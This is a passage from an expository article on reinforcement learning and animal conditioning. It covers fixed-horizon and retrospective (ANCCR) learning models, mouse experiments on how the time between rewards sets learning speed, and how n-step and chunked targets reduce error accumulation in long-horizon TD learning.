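Once the values have converged, subtracting each from the next gives the expected reward on a particular move:

expected reward on move h = [Vₕ(s) − Vₕ₋₁(s)]/γ^(h−1)

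The table includes state D from the second chain, which has the same ordinary value as A but leads to a reward of 0.9 on the second move.

| State | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | Expected rewards on moves 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0, 0, 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0, 0.9, 0 |

Subtraction amplifies errors much less than inverting a Laplace transform does. If V₂ for A is too high by 0.01, the expected reward on the second move is too high by 0.011 and the expected reward on the third is too low by 0.012. In the earlier example, the same error in one of the four discounted values produced a false penalty of almost 8. Dividing by γ^(h−1) magnifies errors at long delays, but the learner can avoid this by setting γ to 1, since a sum over a fixed number of moves is finite without discounting.

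Using fixed horizons also removes a cause of instability. TD learning can diverge when the learner estimates values with a formula or network instead of a table and trains on experience from a policy other than the one it is evaluating. This happens partly because updating the estimates can change their own targets, which creates a feedback loop. With fixed horizons, V₁ learns from actual rewards alone. Once V₁ settles, V₂ has a stable target, then V₃ does, and so on. De Asis and colleagues tested this on a seven-state problem that Leemon Baird designed to make TD diverge. In 1,000 runs with a 100-step horizon, the estimates swung widely at first but consistently converged to the correct values.

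The learner must store one value per state and make one update per step for every horizon. Sutton described the basic procedure in 1988 but did not test it because of these demands. De Asis and colleagues reduce them with n-step targets, so that the learner needs only every nth horizon. For a horizon of 100 steps, the number of operations per step falls from 100 to 19 when n = 10. The timeline becomes coarser, since subtracting successive values then gives only the total reward in each block of ten moves.

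### Timelines in agents that choose

The picture changes when the learner has to choose its own actions. In fixed-horizon Q-learning, each horizon has its own best action:

Qₕ(s, a) ← Qₕ(s, a) + α[r + γ × (highest Qₕ₋₁ in s′) − Qₕ(s, a)]

This solves the problem of the room with two paths. The values for horizons of two to seven moves lead the agent to the reward of 1, and those for longer horizons lead it to the reward of 10. But the values no longer form a timeline. With γ = 1, the best total from the room is 1 for a horizon of seven moves and 10 for a horizon of eight. Subtracting each value from the next therefore gives a reward of 1 on the second move and 9 on the eighth, which neither path produces. The learner would need two sets of values to have both the expected rewards under one policy and the best total for every deadline.

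De Asis and colleagues tested fixed-horizon Q-learning for performance and stability. In a maze where a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time, a horizon of 16 steps worked considerably better than longer ones, although even an optimal agent needed about 62 steps on average to get out. A horizon of eight was too short. In a simulated moon landing, a deep network with 64 horizons improved more steadily than a standard deep Q-learning program. Both ran without the separate network usually used to stabilize the targets. The standard program diverged immediately at γ = 1. The extra predictions may have helped the network learn useful features, as they did in Fedus and colleagues' Atari programs. Neither test required the agent to act at a particular time.

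Towers and colleagues gave Atari agents an explicit timeline of future rewards. They replaced the single output for each action with 41 outputs, one for each of the next 40 rewards and one for all later rewards. The first output learns from the reward received. Each of the others learns from the preceding output's discounted prediction in the next state, and the last also includes its own discounted prediction from that state. Training only the sum of the outputs failed to produce the correct timeline.

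The agent still chose the action with the highest total, so the timeline did not change how it made decisions. Towers and colleagues began with trained agents and retrained them with the new outputs. On Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, the new agents scored close to or slightly above the originals, and training ran about 10% slower. The researchers were surprised that longer timelines did not make the agents worse.

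The timeline added an account of the agent's expectations. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent predicted a reward roughly every eight or nine steps. It was confident about the first two, at six and 15 steps, but spread the fourth over steps 30 to 40. In a Seaquest scene, the timelines for firing and for waiting differed by one early and one later reward, then converged. The choice affected only when the agent would get the reward, which a small difference between two values could not have shown. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends this breakdown to several types of reward and to other events.

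A timeline with one output per step requires a lot of computation when it spans thousands of steps. Towers and colleagues suggest grouping steps, so that six outputs could cover 30 steps in blocks of five. Equal blocks lose the same amount of detail everywhere, while logarithmic spacing keeps more detail about the near future than the distant future. Neither would suit an agent that has to act on exactly the 500th step, unless it could update its prediction as that step approached.

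### Overlapping cues and changing behavior

Timelines built from associations between pairs of events can overestimate how likely an event is when several cues predict it. In an example from Goh and colleagues, the sound of rain and the sight of wet ground each make thunder more likely, but someone who has heard the rain should not expect thunder any more strongly after seeing the wet ground. If each cue alone suggests a 20% chance of thunder, adding the predictions gives 40%.

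Their solution is to give each cue credit only for what it changes. The learner compares its prediction just before the cue with the prediction afterwards and stores the logarithm of the ratio, separately for each delay. It then predicts

rate of the event = long-run rate × e^(sum of the credits)

If thunder has a long-run chance of 5% and the sound of rain raises it to 20%, rain gets a credit of ln 4, or about 1.39. Seeing wet ground afterwards leaves the prediction at 20%, so wet ground gets a credit close to zero. Because each cue has its own record, the number of units grows in proportion to the number of cues. Five cues with ten delays each need 50 units, whereas a TD learner that tracked every combination of delays would need 100,000 states.

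Separate records of pairs of events are not enough when cues interact. Suppose a tone and a light each come on in half of the trials, independently, and juice follows only if exactly one of them does. Juice then follows in half of the trials with the tone, the same proportion as in all trials, so the association between the tone and the juice does not help predict the juice. The same is true of the light. Howard and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing the trial histories stored at different forgetting rates, or having a deep network recode combinations of events as new events. Either would bring back some of the complexity that separate records avoid.

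Changes in the agent's own behavior are harder to handle. Tiganj and colleagues study only prediction, where the learner's actions do not affect what follows, and leave the choice of actions to later work. Ordinary values also become outdated when the policy changes, but TD learning can spread a correction from one state to all the states that lead to it. A learner that associates cues directly with distant outcomes has to experience each cue again under the new policy. A model that predicts one step at a time takes longer to use, but it can work out the consequences of a plan the agent has never tried. Tiganj and colleagues accept that their timeline would need such a model to evaluate outcomes that depend on a series of choices.

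## The case for learning backwards from rewards

The associations behind a future timeline form whenever one event follows another. *Retrospective learning* is more selective, because the learner waits for a reward and then works out which events tend to precede it. Its supporters argue that animals learn from the intervals between events rather than the number of trials. A TD learner usually has a fixed learning rate α, so a pairing of a tone with juice changes its estimates by about the same amount whether the previous pairing came one minute or ten minutes earlier. Recent experiments show that mice learn roughly ten times as much from a pairing after the longer wait.

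### Rates instead of trials

In 2000, C. R. Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed *Rate Estimation Theory*. On this theory, an animal estimates how many rewards it gets per unit of time while a cue is on, and how many it gets in the experimental chamber in general. It starts responding to the cue once the first rate is high enough compared with the second. In 2009, Peter Balsam and Gallistel expressed this comparison in terms of information. If C is the average time between rewards and T is the delay from the start of the cue to the reward, the two rates are 1/T and 1/C. Their ratio is the cue's *informativeness*:

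(1/T) ÷ (1/C) = C/T

The same calculation applies to punishments. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, gives the example of an animal that has spent six hours in a chamber when a noise comes on and a shock follows one second later. C is 21,600 seconds and T is 1 second, so the ratio is 21,600. Its base-2 logarithm, 14.4 bits, measures how much the noise reduces the animal's uncertainty about when a shock will come. The animal could learn from a single pairing. A probability per trial would not distinguish the noise from the chamber, because after one pairing a shock has followed both on one trial out of one.

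Counting trials also requires deciding what counts as a trial without a reward. Suppose juice arrives at ten random moments in an hour, each in a different minute. Dividing the hour into minutes gives ten rewarded periods and 50 unrewarded ones, while dividing it into seconds gives ten and 3,590. The probability of reward per period falls from 1/6 to 1/360, but the animal's experience is the same and the rate is still ten rewards per hour. Gallistel raises this problem against the Rescorla–Wagner model, a forerunner of TD learning that updates its associations once per trial. The problem is less serious for TD learning because Tallec and colleagues' corrections for step length keep the values stable as steps get shorter.

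Rate Estimation Theory also includes a form of credit assignment. The rates that the animal credits to the cue and to the chamber must add up to the rate it observes when both are present. If shocks come at 0.26 per minute with or without the noise, the animal credits them all to the chamber and none to the noise.

The main evidence came from pigeons learning to peck at a lit key that signaled food. Across 41 groups, Gibbon and colleagues varied the delay from light to food from 1 to 64 seconds and the gap between trials from 6 to 768 seconds. *Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) recounts that longer delays slowed learning and longer gaps sped it up, but the two effects canceled out when both intervals grew by the same factor, a property called timescale invariance. When C/T, the average time between rewards divided by the delay, was above about 4, doubling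 it halved the number of rewards the pigeons needed to learn.

Studies of rats and mice gave mixed results, so Harris and Gallistel trained 14 groups of rats with ratios from 1.5 to 300. A small light inside a food tray signaled a pellet, and the rats' nose pokes into the tray showed when they had started to expect food. Harris and Gallistel described the number of rewards needed, N, with the formula

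N = k(C/T − 1)^s

where k is a constant and s = −1 would match the pigeons. For the rats, s was between −0.60 and −0.68, depending on how strictly they defined learning. At high ratios, a tenfold increase in C/T therefore reduced the number of rewards only about four- or fivefold. Without the four groups that had the highest ratios, s was between −0.75 and −0.93. Harris and Gallistel suspect that the rats in those four groups learned late because they had no experience of finding food in the tray. In a separate experiment, inexperienced rats took a median of 39 seconds to reach the first pellet. A delay that long would reduce a planned ratio of 300 to about 80.

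The ratio predicted when the rats began to respond, but not how much they eventually responded. After long training, their poke rate during the light was about 22 times the reward rate, 1/T, whatever the time between rewards. Harris and Gallistel think earlier studies disagreed because their measures of learning mixed the onset of responding with its eventual level. *Time and Associative Learning*, by Balsam, Drew and Gallistel, also treats these as separate effects. It argues that what an animal learns about time determines how soon, how vigorously and in what form it responds.

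To calculate the rates, an animal needs counts and durations. Gallistel proposes that the brain keeps a time-stamped record of past events and looks back through it when a reward arrives. A more recent model also looks back from rewards but needs much less memory.

### How ANCCR works

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, introduced a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"). Their starting point is that an animal encounters many cues and few rewards. Predicting what will follow every cue is demanding, whereas finding out what came before a reward only requires a memory of recent events. The learner therefore estimates how often the cue precedes a reward, p(cue | reward), and uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the cue:

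p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward)/p(cue)

Suppose that in one hour a tone sounds 20 times and juice comes ten times, eight of them shortly after a tone. Looking back from the juice, p(cue | reward) is 8/10 = 0.8. Juice is half as common as the tone, so p(reward)/p(cue) is 10/20 = 0.5. The product is 0.4, which matches the forward count, since juice followed eight of the 20 tones. The learner had to know how common tones were, but it didn't have to check what followed each one.

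A cue that occurs all the time will precede most rewards by chance, so the learner also needs a baseline. If "shortly after" means within ten seconds, the 20 tones cover at most 200 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, and only about 6% of randomly timed rewards would come shortly after a tone, far below the actual 80%.

In the model, a decaying trace E, like the eligibility traces of TD(λ), replaces the ten-second window. The learner makes two kinds of update:

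At each reward: M ← (1 − α)M + αE(cue)

At every time step, for both the cue and the reward: B ← (1 − α₀)B + α₀E

M is a running average of the cue's trace at the moments when rewards arrive, and it plays the part of p(cue | reward). B is a running average of an event's trace at all moments, so it shows how common the event is. The forward prediction is then

M × B(reward)/B(cue)

Neither update bootstraps, and the learner does not need a chain of states to connect the tone with the juice.

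M changes only at rewards, so it stays the same when the juice stops coming. B(reward) then falls towards zero, and the prediction falls with it. The learner stops expecting juice but still knows that the tone used to precede it.

A cue that reliably precedes reward can itself become an event whose causes are worth finding, so the learner can work backwards along a sequence of cues. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine signals which events are important enough to trigger this search. M doesn't specify the delay between the tone and the juice. In their account, the animal first learns that the tone leads to juice, and a separate process learns how long the juice takes to arrive only after that.

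### Why rarer rewards should teach more

Bayes' rule works only if all its terms describe the same period. Suppose M reflects the past hour, when the tone preceded 80% of rewards, but the base rates reflect only the last minute, which contained two rewards and one tone. The predicted probability would be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is impossible.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, derive the learning rate from this requirement. Each update of B multiplies the weight of everything before it by 1 − α₀. If a time step lasts Δ seconds, there are t/Δ updates in t seconds, and older information keeps a weight of (1 − α₀)^(t/Δ). M changes only when a reward arrives. If the inter-reward interval is I, there are t/I updates in the same time, and the remaining weight is (1 − α)^(t/I). For the two memories to cover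 the same period, these weights must be equal:

(1 − α)^(t/I) = (1 − α₀)^(t/Δ)

Solving for α gives

α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(I/Δ) ≈ α₀I/Δ

The approximation holds when α is small. Since α₀ and Δ are fixed, the amount learned from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards.

In the version that best fitted the data, α₀ was 0.00004 and Δ was 0.2 seconds, so the weight of old information fell to 37% after 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. This made α about nine times as large with a reward every 604 seconds (0.114) as with a reward every 64 seconds (0.013).

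The first equation also implies, surprisingly, that an animal that receives ten times as many rewards per hour should learn no more per hour. This is because the weight remaining on M's starting value depends only on how much time has passed, not on the number of rewards.

### The experiments with mice

Burke and colleagues tested this prediction with thirsty mice whose heads were fixed in front of a spout. A tone sounded for a quarter of a second, and a drop of sugar water followed one second after it ended. One group of 19 mice completed 50 trials a day, with gaps of about 60 seconds between trials. Another group of 19 completed six trials a day, with gaps of about 600 seconds. Both groups spent about an hour a day in the apparatus.

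Burke and colleagues measured learning by extra licking between the tone and the reward. They kept a running total of these licks for each mouse and looked for the trial at which the total began to climb steeply. Mice with 60-second gaps reached this point after 94 trials on average, excluding two that never learned, and mice with 600-second gaps reached it after 8.8.

In some of the mice, Burke and colleagues also measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward learning. A dopamine response to the tone emerged after 36 trials with 60-second gaps and after 3.6 trials with 600-second gaps. It came before the licking by 59 trials with the shorter gaps and by 5 trials with the longer ones.

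Groups with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds followed the same pattern. If the number of trials is inversely proportional to the inter-reward interval, a plot of their logarithms has a slope of −1. The best-fitting line through the four group averages had a slope of −1.06, which was not significantly different from −1. The slope for the dopamine response was −1.04, but it came from only two groups.

The table compares the mice with a simplified version of ANCCR, in which M starts at 0, the tone's trace is 1 whenever a reward arrives, and licking begins when M reaches 0.7. That threshold makes the model match the mice with 60-second gaps, and the other rows follow from the learning-rate rule. The time between rewards includes the trial and three seconds for drinking.

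| Gap between trials | Time between rewards | α | Rewards needed in the model | Trials needed by the mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 34 s | 0.007 | 176 | 176 |
| 60 s | 64 s | 0.013 | 94 | 94 |
| 300 s | 304 s | 0.059 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 600 s | 604 s | 0.114 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 3,600 s | 3,604 s | 0.514 | 2 | 3.6 |

Multiplying the number of trials by the time between rewards gives about 85 to 100 minutes of training for each of the first four groups, even though the gaps between rewards differed 20-fold.

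The proportional relationship did not hold in the last group, five mice that had two trials a day. The line through the other groups predicted that they would learn after 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6, or more than three and a half hours of training. Their dopamine response emerged after two trials. The simplified model cannot learn from a fraction of a reward, so 1.3 rounds up to two, which explains only part of the difference. In August 2026, Burke, Taylor and colleagues published a *Publisher Correction* that replaced misaligned plots of one of these mice's licks but did not change any results.

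Learning about shocks followed the same rule. Mice with about 135 seconds between shocks learned to freeze at a warning tone in a third as many pairings as mice with about 45 seconds between them.

Mice with 600-second gaps also had fewer trials a day, which could have helped them learn. The sugar water may have stayed more novel or desirable, and the mice had more nights to consolidate each trial. To test this, Burke and colleagues gave another group six trials a day with 60-second gaps. By about the 40th trial, the tone raised this group's licking by 0.9 licks per second, compared with 3.7 for mice with 600-second gaps and 1.1 for the original group with 60-second gaps.

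Another possibility is that mice learn during a long gap that the apparatus alone brings no reward, which makes the tone stand out. To test this, Burke and colleagues kept six mice in the apparatus for about 55 minutes after their six closely spaced trials. These mice also learned slowly, with an increase of 1.7 licks per second. Averaged over the whole session, they received a reward about every ten minutes, just like the mice with 600-second gaps. A theory that calculates the interval between rewards by dividing the total time in the apparatus by the number of rewards would therefore wrongly predict fast learning, whether it used the result in C/T or in ANCCR's learning rate.

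The number of sounds did not explain the difference either. Mice still learned in nine trials when other tones, never followed by a reward, played about once a minute during the 600-second gaps. In the last control, mice also received two drops of chocolate milk during each gap. The shorter intervals between rewards should have raised the number of trials to about 27 if every reward counted equally, or left it at about 8.5 if only sugar water counted. The mice took 12 trials, so they seem to have tracked the intervals for the two rewards mostly separately, with some generalization between sweet liquids.

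### What the model comparison rules out

Burke and colleagues compared four models by simulating all five gap lengths. One was TD learning with microstimuli, which could explain the effect of spacing because a short gap can itself acquire value, making the tone less surprising. A second TD model had a learning rate that increased with the inter-reward interval, using a rule borrowed from ANCCR.

The third was Allan Wagner's SOP model, which psychologists have long used to explain the benefits of spacing. In this model, each stimulus has many elements that become active, pass through a recovery state and then return to rest. The cue and reward become associated when elements of both are active together. After a short gap, many elements are still recovering and cannot become active, so the animal learns less. Once nearly all have recovered, a longer gap adds little to learning.

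The comparison used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which normally combines a model's error with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Burke and colleagues left out the penalty, because only a few parameters could affect the results and ANCCR had the fewest. With n for the number of mice, the formula was

AIC = n × ln(mean squared error)

where the errors were differences between the logarithms of the predicted and observed numbers of trials. Lower scores are better. A model's support relative to the best one is e^(−d/2), where d is the difference between their scores.

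| Model | AIC | Relative support |
|---|---|---|
| ANCCR | 347.2 | 1 |
| TD with a scaled learning rate | 352.7 | 0.064 |
| SOP | 373.5 | 0.000002 |
| TD with microstimuli | 445.5 | 4 × 10⁻²² |

The scores are strong evidence against microstimulus TD with a fixed learning rate. Burke and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of settings, and even the best combination needed more total training time as the gaps grew. SOP produced some benefit from longer gaps but also needed more total training time as they grew.

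The case against TD with a scaled learning rate is much weaker. This model is about 16 times less well supported than ANCCR, but Burke and colleagues kept the settings that had worked best with a fixed learning rate and tried only six values for the new scaling constant. A wider search might have reduced the difference in support. However, the model also needed more training time with longer gaps and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response. The comparison also did not include recurrent networks or semi-Markov models, which represent waiting times differently.

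Burke and colleagues' main objection to the scaled model is that the scaling rule is arbitrary in TD learning. TD learning updates its estimates at every step, so nothing in the method links the learning rate to the time between rewards. In ANCCR, the link follows from Bayes' rule. This is an advantage, but Burke and colleagues also had to adjust the published version of ANCCR to include the scaling rule. TD learning does not require a fixed α either, as Hutter and Legg's method shows, although their rate doesn't depend on the time between rewards.

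### Replies from defenders of TD learning

In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a neuroscientist who studies dopamine responds to the original ANCCR paper. The neuroscientist argues that TD learning looks backwards too, since an error at the time of the reward corrects the values of earlier states. On this view, the important difference is what the two methods learn. TD learning constantly estimates value, while ANCCR estimates conditional probabilities, mostly when an event occurs that the animal already knows is significant. The neuroscientist also disputes the claim that ANCCR needs less memory, pointing out that the TD backgammon program ran on the limited computers of the 1990s.

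Another criticism is that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of TD learning, and that other versions can explain some of the same results. Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every version, because a modeler can choose almost any set of states. They see this as a weakness of TD learning, since it makes the theory unfalsifiable unless its defenders commit to particular states. Burke and colleagues' results provide a more specific test, because a successful version would have to produce a slope close to −1 across gaps from 30 to 600 seconds.

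Replay might allow a TD learner to do this. If an animal mentally repeats a rewarded trial at a steady rate during the gaps, a 600-second gap allows ten times as many repetitions as a 60-second one. Burke and colleagues argue that the unrewarded tones in their control experiment should then have competed for replay and slowed learning, but learning was not slower. Although this objection doesn't apply to replay that favors rewarded trials, they consider such replay so similar to ANCCR that it might be how the brain carries out retrospective learning. It is also hard to explain with replay why their mice that stayed for an extra 55 minutes learned no faster, since those mice had plenty of time for replay after their last reward.

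Other experiments have tested directly whether animals learn by looking back from a reward to the cues before it. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards that did not follow the original cue, which lowers p(cue | reward), the probability that the cue came before a given reward. Extra rewards without a cue weakened the original association more than extra rewards that followed a different cue. Simple retrospective learning predicts no difference, because the original cue is missing before the extra reward in both cases. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that animals may partly treat two cues for the same reward as one, which would protect the association when every reward follows some cue.

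### Which interval matters

Burke and colleagues' main result does not show whether learning depends on the inter-reward interval (C) alone or on its ratio to the delay from tone to reward (T). The delay was 1.25 seconds in all of their reward experiments, so increasing C tenfold also increased C/T tenfold. Harris and Gallistel cite the result as evidence for the ratio.

To separate the two rules, Burke and colleagues gave ten mice sugar water after only half of the tones, keeping the usual 60-second gaps between tones. This doubled the average time between rewards to about 128 seconds. It also doubled the total delay per reward, because the mice now heard two tones for each reward, so C/T stayed the same. The mice should still have needed about 91 rewards if the ratio governs learning, but only about 44 if the inter-reward interval does. The eight mice that learned took 45 rewards. By then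 they had heard 87 tones, about as many as mice that were rewarded after every tone.

When only one tone in ten led to a reward, the dopamine response emerged after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed by mice with 600-second gaps and a reward on every trial. The licking results were less clear. Licking began after a median of 16 rewards, compared with eight for the mice with 600-second gaps and 89 for those with 60-second gaps. Mice with uncertain rewards also licked less overall, even when their dopamine responses were normal, so licking is a less sensitive measure of what they had learned.

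Tones without rewards did little harm, although animals that have often heard a tone on its own are usually slower to learn about it later. ANCCR can account for both findings. Hearing the tone alone raises its base rate, B(cue), so the tone has to precede more rewards before the association exceeds what chance would produce.

Other evidence favors the ratio. Harris and Gallistel found that, in rats, the logarithm of C/T correlated with the logarithm of the number of rewards needed at −0.84 to −0.92. The correlation was still −0.64 to −0.69 after they controlled for C, whereas C had no significant effect after they controlled for C/T. They also review an earlier experiment in which omitting two out of three rewards did not affect conditioning in rats, as the ratio rule predicts.

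Experiments on cue length also conflict with Rate Estimation Theory, which predicts that a shorter cue should need fewer trials. Austen and Sanderson (2020), in *Cue duration determines response rate but not rate of acquisition*, reanalyzed an experiment with a 10-second cue and a 40-second cue and found that mice learned about both equally quickly, though they responded more to the shorter one. The equal speed of learning would fit a rule based only on the inter-reward interval. *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* reports that the level of responding depended on the delay before the reward and not on the reward rate during the cue, which also contradicts Rate Estimation Theory.

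The pigeon experiments are the hardest to reconcile with such a rule. When Gibbon and colleagues lengthened the delay and the gap by the same factor, the pigeons needed the same number of rewards to learn. Suppose every interval were stretched tenfold for the mice with 60-second gaps, so that a reward came 12.5 seconds after the tone started and about 640 seconds after the previous reward. C/T would be unchanged, so the ratio rule predicts that the mice would again need about 94 trials, whereas Burke and colleagues' line predicts about eight. ANCCR's decaying trace does not remove this conflict, because the trace lasts longer when rewards are further apart. It would be as strong as before at the time of the reward, while α would be almost ten times larger.

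## The case for shorter chains of estimates

ANCCR connects a tone with juice without estimating anything for the moments in between. A program that controls a robot can't skip the intermediate states so easily, because it must choose an action in each one. Researchers who train such programs on long tasks mostly think TD learning struggles with long delays because of repeated bootstrapping, not because it lacks a clock. When a reward is a thousand steps away, its effect reaches the first state through a thousand estimates, each of which passes on errors. On this view, the learner needs fewer estimates between the state and the reward.

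### How errors accumulate

In the chain from A to B to C, the table of values converged to the correct numbers. A neural network that estimates values for millions of states never fits its targets perfectly. Suppose its output for each state is 0.01 above the target. C's value is then 1.01 instead of 1. B's target is 0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909, so its value is 0.919 instead of 0.9. A's value is 0.9 × 0.919 + 0.01, or about 0.837, instead of 0.81. The TD error is only −0.01 in each state, but A's value is too high by 0.027.

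Along a fixed path, the errors follow a simple rule:

error in V(s) = (V(s) − its target) + γ × error in V(s′)

Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the error in a state's value is the discounted sum of all the TD errors from that state onwards. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) derive the undiscounted version in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* and conclude that a small TD error does not guarantee an accurate value.

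If no estimate misses its target by more than ε, the error in a value is at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

With targets that span h steps, each estimate depends on the one h steps later, so the bound becomes

ε(1 + γ^h + γ^2h + …) = ε/(1 − γ^h)

For γ = 0.99, the first bound is 100ε. For h = 10, γ^h is about 0.904 and the second bound is about 10.5ε. Song, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* that the reduction approaches a factor of h as γ approaches 1.

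The length of a chain of estimates can determine whether a value is useful. In a sequence of 100 states with a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.99, the first state is worth 0.37. If every estimate is 0.01 above its target, one-step TD learning overestimates the first state by 0.63. Ten-step targets reduce the overestimate to 0.07 because the chain then contains only 10 estimates.

These figures assume that all the errors have the same sign. Random errors partly cancel, and Song and colleagues prove that the mean squared error then settles at no more than σ²/(1 − γ²), where σ is the typical noise in one update. At γ = 0.99, this bound gives a typical error of 7.1σ. Ten-step targets replace γ with γ¹⁰, which lowers it to 2.3σ, a threefold improvement instead of a nearly tenfold one. However, errors often do have the same sign, because a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate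 tends to pick one it has overestimated.

### A lock with thousands of states

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with a simulated combination lock. Its states form a line, and each has two possible actions. The correct action moves the learner forward one state, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the end, so with γ = 1 a state's value under the best policy is minus the number of steps left.

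One experiment compared two versions of deep Q-learning, one with one-step targets and the other with 64-step targets, trained on recorded data from locks with 256 to 4,096 states. In the largest lock, information from the end has to pass through about 4,000 estimates to reach the start with one-step targets, but only about 64 with 64-step targets. The correct values are the same in both cases.

The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the lock grew. The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the correct ones, especially in states far from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower changes to the targets helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues could not rule out that a much larger network with a very low learning rate would eventually succeed.

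Adding elapsed time to the lock's states would not have helped the learner, because each state is already distinct and determines how many steps remain. But shorter chains cannot make up for a state that lacks necessary information about time. If the state is only "silence" while the learner waits for juice, even Monte Carlo learning, which does no bootstrapping, gives every moment of the wait the same value.

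Xu and colleagues repeated the lock experiment and found that the one-step learner's error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. Making the chain eight times longer would not normally increase the error that much if the estimates were equally accurate, so the individual estimates probably got worse too. Slow learning may be part of the reason, since training stopped after a million updates regardless of the lock's size.

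### A billion recorded transitions

Park and colleagues also studied four simulated robot tasks. In one, a humanoid robot must cross a giant maze. In two others, a robot arm must solve the puzzle Lights Out by pressing buttons on grids of 20 and 24. In the last, the arm must move eight cubes to requested positions. The programs learned *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, and had to reach whatever goal the researchers specified.

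Scripted robots produced up to a billion transitions for each task by wandering through the maze, pressing random buttons or moving random cubes. This is about 1,000 times more data than researchers normally use. The programs received exact positions instead of camera images, in order to remove other sources of difficulty.

None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Their scores often leveled off far below 100% as the amount of data grew. A network with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times larger than before, improved some scores but did not solve the tasks. The recordings probably did not cause these failures, because the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts.

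Park and colleagues then changed one of the TD programs to use n-step targets, without changing its network or training objective. Its scores improved substantially on many tasks, but it still failed with the eight cubes. The policy seems to be the problem there. Even with perfect values, a single network has to work out the next small movement from the current scene and a distant goal, and this relationship becomes more complicated as the goal gets further away.

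Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of estimates and the distance over which the policy plans. One network generates several states that the robot could reach n steps later. SHARSA uses values learned with n-step targets to choose which of these to aim for, and a second network imitates the recorded actions that lead to such states. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered all of them. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) report that SHARSA succeeded with the eight cubes in 15% of attempts.

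Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, gives a simple estimate of what such a hierarchy can gain. Suppose every estimate adds an error of at most ε, and a task takes T = 1,000 steps. One-step TD learning can accumulate an error of 1,000ε. If the upper level makes one estimate every c steps and the lower level covers each gap with one-step estimates, the bound is

(T/c + c)ε

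which is lowest at about 63ε, when c is about 32. If the lower level also takes actions in blocks of k = 10, the bound becomes (T/c + c/k)ε and falls to 20ε at c = 100. Using blocks of ten without the hierarchy would give 100ε. The calculation leaves out how the two levels affect each other during training, and Jawaid presents it as a source of intuition, not as a guarantee.

### The bias of longer targets

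In the chain from A to B to C, longer targets seemed to have no drawback except waiting, because the learner had no choices to make. When the learner can choose, an n-step target includes the rewards that followed someone else's actions. If some of those actions were poor, the target underestimates what a better policy could achieve. Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods, including SHARSA, assume that the recorded behavior is close to optimal over short stretches.

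Xu and colleagues express the trade-off for a task of H steps as

(typical error)² ≈ (H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²a²

Here L is the mean squared TD error and a is how much worse, on average, a recorded action is than the policy the learner is evaluating. Longer targets shrink the first term and increase the second. If H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, one-step targets give a typical error of about 3.2. With ten-step targets, the error falls to 1.3 if a is 0.001 but rises to 9.1 if a is 0.01.

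In the combination lock task, Xu and colleagues replaced 0.2% of the later actions in each recording with wrong ones. About 12% of the 64-step recordings then contained a mistake, which was enough to make the 64-step learner's values diverge. The mistakes did not affect one-step learning.

The proposed remedy, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning, checks each recorded action before extending the target through it. The program generates several alternative actions that resemble the recorded behavior and compares their estimated values with that of the recorded action. If the recorded action is at least as good as the best alternative, the target continues for another step. Otherwise, the program bootstraps there. On the corrupted locks, this method gave smaller errors than both one-step and 64-step learning at every length.

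On six groups of robot tasks, the method succeeded in 74% of attempts after offline training and further practice, compared with 49% for eight-step targets, the best of the ordinary TD methods. The same program without the check was the weakest on average. Yet 77% of the method's targets spanned only one step, 17% spanned two, and none spanned more than six, so the average was less than 1.5 steps. Performance therefore depends on which actions the targets skip over as well as on the number of estimates in the chain. The check uses the program's own value estimates, so it can give the wrong result when those are wrong.

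*Action chunking* avoids the bias by having the program estimate the value of a whole sequence of h actions and then carry it out without interruption. An h-step target is correct for a recorded sequence because it describes the result of exactly those actions. But if a cube slips during the second of ten actions, the arm has to finish the other eight before it can respond. The program also has to choose among possible sequences, which far outnumber single actions.

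Song and colleagues tried to keep the benefit without this drawback. They trained a one-step learner alongside a chunked one and added a penalty when the one-step values differed too much from the chunked values. The robot still chose one action at a time. On tasks where a robot arm handled objects, the combined program succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 38% for a one-step program and 57% for a chunked one. On navigation tasks, it succeeded in 35%, compared with 49% for the one-step program and 8% for the chunked one. Song and colleagues think that walking requires quick reactions, which makes chunked values unreliable and a poor guide for the one-step learner.

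### Joining two halves

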